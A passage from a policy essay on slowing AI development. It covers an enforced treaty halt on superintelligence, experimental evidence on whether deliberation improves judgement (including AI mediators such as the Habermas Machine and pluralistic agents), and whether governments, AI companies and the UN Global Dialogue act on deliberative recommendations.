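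The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × $10^{16}$ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach $10^{24}$. Anyone trying to train a large model illegally would need many more chips, and inspectors could look for them. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips by following supply chains, monitoring electricity use and listening to whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the monitoring.

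Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would compound to a factor of 243 over five years. A model that once took $10^{24}$ operations would then take about $4 \times 10^{21}$, which is below the level where monitoring starts. Sixteen H100s could train it in three days.

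The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) develops ways to check such a ban, but leaves open which research it should cover. Governments would have to decide, for instance, how to treat a method for training a model across many small sites, which would save honest companies money but also help cheats hide from inspectors.

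### When enforcement could start a war

A state that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, treaty members would apply diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, then use whatever means they judged necessary to disrupt the project. Members would promise to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against outsiders. Yudkowsky was more explicit in *Time* in 2023, writing that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

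The treaty's red lines are clearer than MAIM's because its limits are numerical. It also treats any unauthorised development beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Developers therefore could not excuse a breach by claiming a harmless purpose, but even a minor or accidental breach could lead to an accusation of endangering the whole world.

The main objection is that enforcement could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence as comparable in danger to a large nuclear exchange, so bombing a data centre could look proportionate to people who agree with them. A government that thinks the risk is tiny would see it as an unprovoked attack, and if it has nuclear weapons, it may retaliate with them, as nuclear powers have always threatened to. Sanctions and export controls would probably be enough against a weak state,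 but they might not be enough against Russia, and they would be much less effective against China or the United States, which are supposed to lead the enforcement.

The draft gives those two countries special powers because nobody could make them comply. They would be the first members of an executive council that acts by consensus and approves challenge inspections (searches of suspicious sites). As written, the draft seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own satellites and spies, and could treat a refusal as evidence of cheating. But the two would then be relying on their own power and judgement, much as they do under MAIM.

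Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement may not be needed. If leaders everywhere understood how dangerous a race was, no state would want to build superintelligence unless it expected another to do so, and the prospect of conflict would be enough of a deterrent. This is plausible for states that share this view of the danger, but a treaty also has to deal with those that don't, including a government that is confident it can control a superintelligence and wants the only one.

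Enforcement has drawbacks even when it succeeds. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up beneficial AI and America's lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and creates surveillance powers that an authoritarian government might abuse. They think superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would be a worse threat to freedom. That may well be true, but the argument will persuade only readers who think somebody is likely to build superintelligence soon and keep control of it.

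The enforced halt needs more negotiation than a lead or MAIM does. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition therefore has to include nearly every state and offer them benefits such as security and access to AI for permitted uses.

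The US and Chinese governments would first have to want a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to one. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and moving towards the full treaty as political will grows. Threats can't create that will in the two strongest countries, so someone has to persuade their leaders that the danger is real, with evidence that both governments accept.

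## Does deliberation improve judgement?

Even an enforced halt depends on people persuading one another that the danger is real, and it isn't obvious that discussion brings people closer to the truth. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes mixed results from earlier research on citizens' assemblies, with some assemblies making better decisions and others worse, and some bringing opinions together while others drove them apart. The results also depend on what researchers measure, because after a discussion people may know more, agree more, dislike each other less or decide better, and any of these can happen without the others.

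### A weekend in Dallas

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, runs mini-publics called deliberative polls. He surveys a random sample of people, has them discuss the issues with the help of balanced briefings and opposing experts, and then surveys them again. Unlike members of most citizens' assemblies, the participants aren't asked for a joint recommendation.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend of briefings and discussions in September 2019. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions at about the same time, but had no briefings or discussions. Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite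 sides, and at least 15% of each party chose the extreme rating (0 or 10) on their party's side.

The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the parties converged significantly more than they did in the control group. These five proposals show how differently that could happen:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
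|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

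In every row both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap changed because one moved further than the other. They seem to have been responding to the same arguments rather than splitting the difference, which would have moved them towards each other. Democrats, for instance, worried about the cost of some proposals and about a national minimum wage that ignored local differences.

A slanted briefing could also move both parties in the same direction. But experts with opposing views had checked the materials, and opinion moved left on immigration and right on several spending proposals, so a consistent partisan slant is unlikely to explain the changes. The briefing on any single issue could still have been slanted.

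The voters who began at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of that movement would happen without deliberation, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, and people rarely answer a long questionnaire the same way twice. The control group is needed to account for this, since its most extreme members had the same room to move. All 26 changes remained significant when Fishkin and colleagues compared the two groups.

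Democrats and Republicans also came to feel more warmly toward each other. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

Much of the change in opinion seems to have been temporary. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, participants' political attitudes moderated in the short run but eventually returned to what they had been, although participants remained more likely to take part in civic life. Fishkin and colleagues also mention that some effects faded, but the two groups' voting intentions still differed sharply more than a year later. Fading effects are a minor problem for an assembly that makes its recommendation on the last afternoon, but they would be a serious one for a slowdown in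 AI that needs public support for years.

### When like-minded people talk

In Colorado, by contrast, discussion increased polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens in groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart.

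Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar among the three, calls this group polarisation and gives two causes. The first is that people hear more arguments for one side than for the other. Suppose six people discuss a climate treaty and each brings a different argument, five in favour and one against. Each supporter hears four new arguments for the treaty and one against it, and will probably leave more confident, although nobody has lied or applied any pressure. In a group split three against three, each supporter would hear two new arguments in favour and three against. The second cause is social comparison, in which people notice where their friends and allies stand and shift their own views to keep up with them.

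Fishkin's design works against both causes. Random assignment put Democrats and Republicans in the same groups of about 13, and the briefings gave the best evidence on each side of every proposal. Moderators kept their views to themselves and made sure each group covered the opposing arguments. The groups never held a vote or a show of hands, and participants recorded their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. Sunstein (2000) had already noticed that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise, and he credited the briefing materials.

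Keeping opinions confidential probably matters less than having a balanced group. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike after discussion. Those participants had changed their minds, or at least weren't just performing for the group. Including a few people with opposing views might have prevented this.

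The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributed. But Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the features separately, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Together with the Colorado results, this suggests that people need both good information and discussion with people who disagree with them. A meeting attended only by AI safety researchers, or only by one company's executives, resembles the Boulder discussions more than the Dallas ones.

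The Colorado experiment also shows why agreement is a poor measure of good judgement. Within each set of like-minded people, consensus increased and the diversity of opinion fell. A researcher who had visited only Boulder and measured only agreement would have called the experiment a success. Under the jury theorem, deliberation might even have made a majority vote less reliable, because people who have persuaded one another no longer make independent errors.

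America in One Room doesn't show that anybody's judgement became more accurate either. Fishkin and colleagues report in an appendix that participants gained knowledge, but there is no agreed right answer to how many refugees a country should admit, and they don't claim to have found one. They leave the argument from knowledge to theorists such as Landemore and recommend deliberative polls as a way to learn what the public would want if it had thought about an issue properly. Their results support that more modest claim fairly well.

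### The Habermas Machine

Deliberative polls are expensive, and a moderator can handle only one small group at a time. To address these limits, Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Typically, five people take part without ever talking to each other directly. Each privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine then drafts a "group statement" that all of them are predicted to endorse.

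It does this by simulating an election. One language model writes several candidate statements, and a second predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a ranked-choice voting rule. The real participants then rank the top-ranked statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to draft new statements for another vote. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

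A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), argues for using rankings rather than scores because people can manipulate scores by exaggerating. Suppose Ann and Ben each give statement X 7 points and statement Y 5, while Carl gives X 4 and Y 6. X wins by 18 to 16. If Carl instead gives X 0 and Y 10, Y wins by 20 to 14. With rankings, Carl can only report that he prefers Y, so X wins by two to one. Rankings don't prevent all manipulation, since Carl can still write an opinion that misrepresents his views.

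Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group served as the mediator, with some training and the promise of a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

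This is a small advantage over amateurs. The experiment did not test professional mediators, and it included no round of criticism for the human mediators' statements. *Habermas Machine*, an online review, calls the advantage slight and says that human mediators increased agreement about as much as the machine did. Tessler and colleagues think that speed and scale matter more than outperforming people, because the machine writes a statement in seconds and a human takes minutes.

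The criticisms helped. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine wrote some of the new drafts without using them. People ranked the drafts that used the criticisms above those that didn't.

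Participants' opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's percentage of the group from the larger side's, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, roughly equivalent to one person in every five groups switching to the larger side. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

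Another 372 people who exchanged opinions without a mediator showed no such movement. But they only read and rated each other's written opinions, without discussing them, so the result doesn't show that the machine does better than ordinary discussion, let alone the weekend of deliberation in Dallas.

On average, people's views shifted towards the majority's, while the revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's. Minority members made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. The machine therefore doesn't appear to suppress dissenting views, though it seems to make dissenters somewhat more likely to end up agreeing with the majority.

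Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure online with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The procedure included no experts or fact-finding stage, and the machine cannot check what people tell it. If all five members of a group believe the same falsehood, the machine may turn it into a well-written statement that they all endorse.

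### Is endorsement the right target?

Much of the later writing on the Habermas Machine questions its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) collects several objections. Volpe points out that Habermas didn't think people should organise a discussion around reaching consensus, so a machine that maximises endorsement may conflict with the free communication he had in mind. Others worry that participants can't trace how the system used their words or contest the way it represents them.

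Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can report a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of one. Such statements are useful for a mediator to produce, but they make high endorsement harder to interpret, because people also endorse vague statements. Nearly everyone could sign a statement that AI should develop neither recklessly fast nor needlessly slowly, but it would not help Congress decide whether a waiting period should last 60 days or 90.

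The machine might also treat minorities less well in much larger groups. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five and think that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the example of a transit plan that attracts 10,000 comments, of which 200 are about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might file those under "community impact" or drop them. A lone dissenter in a group of five can read the draft and object, but the 200 commenters, who are 2% of the total, may never learn what happened to their comments. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether AI tools protect rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and thinks that public bodies should not use a tool that fails. This requirement seems sensible, and the results from small groups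 don't satisfy it.

### Deliberation about AI

Most of this research is about ordinary politics. The best-known attempt to apply public input to an AI model, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, provides little evidence about whether deliberation improves judgement. Weinberg calls it and the Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies, which gather public views on AI, promising but "still nascent". Anthropic collected principles from the public through Polis, where users cannot reply to each other, so nobody has to answer an objection. Comparing a model trained on these principles with one trained on the company's own principles can test the principles and the training method, but it can't show whether taking part made anyone's opinion of AI better informed.

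Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested deliberation on AI policy more directly, using AI systems called pluralistic agents to do most of the talking. Each agent interviews someone about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. This is attractive because it takes very little of the person's time. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on a similar system, points out that tools like the Habermas Machine speed up mediation but still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

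Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans each try three procedures in random order. Each procedure produced a policy that divided a budget between four priorities in AI safety. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. In the first procedure people joined the discussion themselves, in the second an agent spoke for them, and in the third a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. When asked to compare the three, people gave the first an average satisfaction score of 7.6 out of 10, the second 6.9 and the third 6.1.

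Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person. That figure comes from one of their questionnaires, and the results differ on their other measures. The effects below are in standard deviations, and the last column is the first effect divided by the second.

| What participants rated | Agent compared with single model | Taking part compared with single model | Share of the difference recovered |
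|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, in the questionnaire after each procedure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | about 82% |
| Satisfaction, when comparing all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | about 58% |
| Satisfaction during the procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | about 40% |

People thought having an agent speak for them was nearly as fair as speaking for themselves, but they enjoyed it less, especially while it was happening. One complained that the agent "was steamrolled".

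### Can a simulated participant stand in for a person?

This study had two kinds of simulated participant. Agents spoke for real people, most of whom agreed afterwards that their agent had represented them accurately. The other speakers were invented personas with life stories written by a language model. Human participants held discussions only with AI speakers. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether people would rather have an agent or discuss the issue directly with other humans, opinion split evenly.

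AI agents representing invented personas are poor substitutes for the public. In an earlier experiment, Anthis and colleagues had such agents draft rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get some lasting disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. They also cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's views as a debate went on. A simulated assembly could therefore produce a consensus that exists only in the model. No real person has accepted the result, so it adds nothing to the policy's legitimacy, but the simulation could help organisers find flaws in a question before they put it to people.

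An agent for a real person has a better claim to be heard, but its influence depends partly on factors unrelated to the person's reasons. Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions across 5,947 simulated discussions and measured how close the final budget came to what each persona wanted. If a persona wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, a fifth of the money is misallocated from the persona's point of view, so the similarity is 80 points. Agents achieved greater similarity when they were told to write more or cooperate less, when they spoke later, and when they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. Telling them to argue more logically made no significant difference.

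That last result is discouraging for anyone who hopes agents will yield to better arguments. People with less cooperative agents also liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves, so users would have some reason to choose a stubborn agent. If everyone did, the discussion would resemble bargaining. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how much each agent may say, which could help, but they haven't tested it.

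Deliberation is supposed to change the participants. Lazar and Manuali objected to AI deputies because citizens would miss the experience of changing their minds, and this study only partly supports their objection. People's own preferred budgets shifted by 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and by 15.4 when they took part themselves, a small but statistically significant difference. The study had no group that answered the questions twice without deliberating, so some of the shift in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency. The shifts also don't show whether people's new budgets were wiser than their old ones.

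An agent can reasonably represent someone's considered view in a meeting that person would never have attended, but it can't consider the question for them. If someone has thought about AI for only five minutes, the agent will represent an opinion formed in five minutes, and the person's judgement won't have improved much, however well the agent argues.

### Stakes, enemies and liars

None of these experiments resembles a negotiation over frontier AI. The voters in Dallas lost nothing if they changed their minds, and they had no government or shareholders to answer to. Higher stakes might improve reasoning. Fishkin and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements and think those judgements will affect somebody's life. But a negotiator whose country or company would lose from a concession also has a strong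 motive to find reasons against it.

A little evidence comes from divided societies. After a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. That is encouraging, because the distrust there was far deeper than ordinary partisan dislike. But the participants were private citizens, and neither community was relying on them to protect its security, as the United States and China would rely on their officials.

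Deception is the largest gap. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine needs participants who are willing to contribute in good faith, and their system cannot detect those who aren't. Anthis and colleagues tested one mild form of dishonesty by telling some agents to exaggerate the budget they wanted. Those agents had more influence than agents that gave no figures, but less than agents that stated their figures honestly. This doesn't show that honesty gives more influence in general, because the agents exaggerated only what a persona wanted, whereas a company that understates how dangerous its model is, or a government that hides a data centre, misleads people about facts.

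Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving groups a question with a known answer, privately giving some of the evidence to one or two members, and paying those members if the group got it wrong. Comparing these groups with honest ones, and with people who answered alone, would show how much deception a good moderator or a well-briefed group can withstand. The experiment would also measure whether the decisions were correct, which neither the Dallas weekend nor the Habermas Machine experiments could do.

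## Do those with power act on what deliberation recommends?

A panel can reason well about AI and still change nothing if nobody with power acts on its conclusions. Many critics of deliberation expect the powerful to act only on conclusions that already suit them. Some also think the discussion favours the powerful from the start.

### Reasons to refuse the invitation

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the American political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation itself rewards people who speak calmly and in general terms, and that these people often already have money and education. She drew on studies of American juries, where men and people of higher status spoke more and became foreman more often. Jurors' equal votes did not give them equal influence. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe how things look from their own position without having to seek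 common ground. On a panel about AI and work, a call-centre worker could describe training the system that replaced her, and the panel could not dismiss her account for lacking a policy proposal.

In *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Iris Marion Young imagines an argument between a deliberative democrat and an activist. The democrat wants citizens to reason with their opponents. The activist refuses to deliberate with officials and business leaders, because they choose the agenda and can ignore the result. He prefers pickets, boycotts and sit-ins. Opening the meeting to everyone wouldn't satisfy him, because people would still discuss only the choices that existing institutions leave open. For example, an AI company might ask critics who don't want it to build a new model at all to help decide how the model should talk to teenagers. By attending, they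 would make the company look more legitimate and might get nothing in return. Young supported deliberation, but she gave the activist strong arguments and thought democracy needed both characters.

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), the theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the goal of consensus. She argues that every consensus is the temporary result of somebody's dominance and excludes somebody. In her view, when the winners call it reasonable, they hide the conflict and make the losers look unreasonable. She wants democracy to turn enemies into adversaries instead, who accept each other's right to fight for their views and expect the fight to continue.

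### What deliberative democrats reply

Researchers have tested the factual part of Sanders's objection. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) ran experiments in which small groups had to agree on how to distribute income. When groups decided by majority vote, women in the minority spoke much less than men, as Sanders would expect. The gap disappeared when groups had to decide unanimously, or when they used majority rule but included many women. Alice Siu, who works with Fishkin, found that opinions in American deliberative polls did not consistently move towards those of the more privileged participants. Inequality in discussion is therefore real, but organisers can do quite a lot to reduce it.

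Most deliberative democrats no longer insist on consensus, so part of Mouffe's criticism no longer applies to them. Fishkin never asks participants in his polls to reach a joint conclusion. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue that opponents need to agree only on which values and options deserve to be taken seriously, and can still disagree about which should win. The adversaries in Mouffe's theory also need some agreement of that kind, or they would have no reason to respect each other's right to defend their positions.

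Archon Fung's *Deliberation before the Revolution* (2005) is the best reply to Young's activist. Fung thinks people who believe in deliberation should first assume that their opponents are willing to deliberate, and do all they can to persuade them. They may then put pressure on opponents who still refuse, in proportion to how far the refusal goes. On this view, a boycott would be premature if a company had just opened a serious consultation, but easier to justify if it had already held three and ignored them all.

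None of these replies shows that officials and executives will act on the results. Finding out whether they will requires looking at what happened to actual recommendations.

### France's 149 proposals

The best-known test is France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which followed a protest. In late 2018 the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) blocked roads across France over a rise in fuel tax. President Emmanuel Macron responded with a national debate and then the convention, which asked 150 people chosen by lot to find socially just ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. He probably would not have made this offer without the blocked roads, which supports the position of Young's activist.

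The Convention delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three immediately and said he accepted the other 146. Many of those changed a great deal before they became law.

| What the Convention proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cut the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h | Macron rejected it |
| Put a 4% levy on large dividend payments | Macron rejected it |
| End domestic flights where a train takes under four hours | Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours |
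| Tax cars that weigh over 1,400 kg | The government set the threshold at 1,800 kg |
| Require thorough renovation of buildings by 2040 | Parliament began a gradual ban on letting the least efficient homes |
| Write environmental protection into the constitution | The two chambers could not agree on the wording, so there was no referendum |

Estimates of how many proposals the government adopted vary widely. The government claimed to have taken up about 100, wholly or in part. The environmental news site Reporterre found in early 2021 that about 10% had survived unchanged, 37% had been modified or weakened, and 53% had been dropped. The adoption rate is therefore about 10% if only unchanged proposals count, 28.5% if modified or weakened ones count as half, and 47% if they count in full.

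The definition of "adopted" doesn't explain the whole difference, because even 47% is only 70 proposals. The government also counted measures that it was funding through its recovery plan or pursuing in European negotiations, which a critic might regard as only intentions. A simple count also gives a minor rule the same weight as a renovation programme for millions of homes. The flight ban appears in most lists of successes, but it eventually covered three routes from Paris's Orly airport, which Air France had already given up in return for state aid during the pandemic.

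In February 2021, the members scored the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring the emissions target closer. Macron and parliament could refuse any proposal. The main consequence of refusing was embarrassment, because Macron had promised not to filter the results, and journalists and members kept quoting the promise. The embarrassment did not prevent his re-election in 2022.

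France may be an extreme case because climate policy is expensive and the promise was unusually bold. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities and found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Authorities were less likely to carry out proposals that cost a lot or challenged existing policy, so a high adoption rate can mean that participants made few such proposals.

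### What AI companies did with the public's advice

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI systems. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the experiments to be binding, at least for the time being, so it could ignore the results without breaking a promise. In early 2024 it set up a team to collect public input and build it into its models.

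That work led to a more direct test in August 2025. OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, its staff proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. For instance, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let models write political material tailored to particular audiences, but the company kept its restriction because it feared large-scale manipulation.

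That refusal may well have been right. A company that adopted every majority preference would give up its own judgement about dangers that participants had little time to consider. Explaining which suggestions it had rejected also helped, because outsiders could then criticise OpenAI's reasons. But OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make, and it faced no consequence for refusing except some criticism.

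In Anthropic's 2023 Polis exercise, about 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Anthropic found that the resulting public constitution overlapped by about half with the one it had written itself. It carried only one principle over into a released model, Claude 3 in March 2024. That principle encouraged respect for disability rights, which was worth having, but few people inside or outside the company would have opposed it. Anthropic had not promised to adopt anything or to explain what it left out. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

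Neither company asked the public whether it should build its next model, or how soon. Participants advised only on how a chatbot should behave, where a company gives up much less by sharing control. Young's activist complains about this kind of restricted agenda. There may be an innocent explanation, since it is easier to survey people about a chatbot's behavior than about a company's strategy. But because the agenda was restricted, nobody knows how either company would respond to a recommendation that seriously harmed its interests.

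### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every country but cannot bind any of them. The General Assembly committed to the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and adopted the details by consensus on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, governments and others meet once a year for up to two days "to discuss international cooperation" and share what they have learned. They may discuss only civilian uses of AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary.

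The resolution also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, notes that states do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, which reduces its political weight.

The United States had already spoken against multilateral governance of AI in the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi five months later, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

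The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held six months of consultations from January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of contributor. Only governments gave first priority to capacity-building, which is help for countries that lack the computers, skills and institutions to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

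The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the closing ceremony, which appears in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a co-chair said more than 4,200 participants from 1,800 organisations and nearly 170 states had registered. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives a lower count of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, presumably because some people registered and did not come. Over 60 ministers attended.

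The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. That matters because about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15% is in China, according to the scientific panel's first report (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence.

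### Where the statements diverged

The Estonian co-chair told the opening session that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Mouffe would have little reason to object to that aim, and the statements showed many differences.

One of the clearest differences between governments' statements was over human rights. EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the text of the European Union's statement, describes the EU's approach as "grounded in international human rights law". Australia and Uruguay used similar language. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, finds no mention of human rights in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing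 countries. The post concludes that a human rights approach to AI divides governments. That is probably right, though an omission from one short speech is weak evidence, and Japan's omission may not mean the same as China's.

China's representative wanted AI governance to run mainly through the UN and to focus on capacity-building. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), he defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". Russia complained that chipmakers and cloud companies restrict access to the best technology. The American speaker said that companies often understand AI better than governments do and should be full partners in shaping standards, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. Each position suits the country that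 holds it. China would like to sell AI to states under American pressure, Russia faces export controls, and most of the companies that would be full partners are American.

Few of the statements addressed the danger that worries supporters of a slowdown. EJIL: Talk! reports that the statements contained very little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The Romanian delegate welcomed the separate talks between the leading AI powers, and some governments may have concluded that the question belongs there.

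The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI holds great promise for development but carries risks; unequal access to computing power, data and skills keeps some countries from benefiting; people must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

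The third of these is in tension with the statements that never mentioned human rights. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so the co-chairs could record a convergence on the subject without any government having to accept it. The emphasis on children probably helped, since almost nobody opposes protecting them. The co-chairs also admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

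### Was Geneva worth the trouble?

Officials and researchers who discussed the meeting two weeks later gave it a mixed but fairly positive review, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several thought it was the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving openly available models.

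Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, are harsher. They credit the organisers with bringing complaints about concentrated power into a high-level forum, but think that researchers and campaigners had documented many of the harms long before. The UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and bringing officials, executives and campaigners together doesn't make them equals. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need discussion from harms that are well established, and to use those harms as a basis for mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. Since the Dialogue can't impose these itself, they suggest it give national regulators and campaigners tools such as procurement standards and incident reporting.

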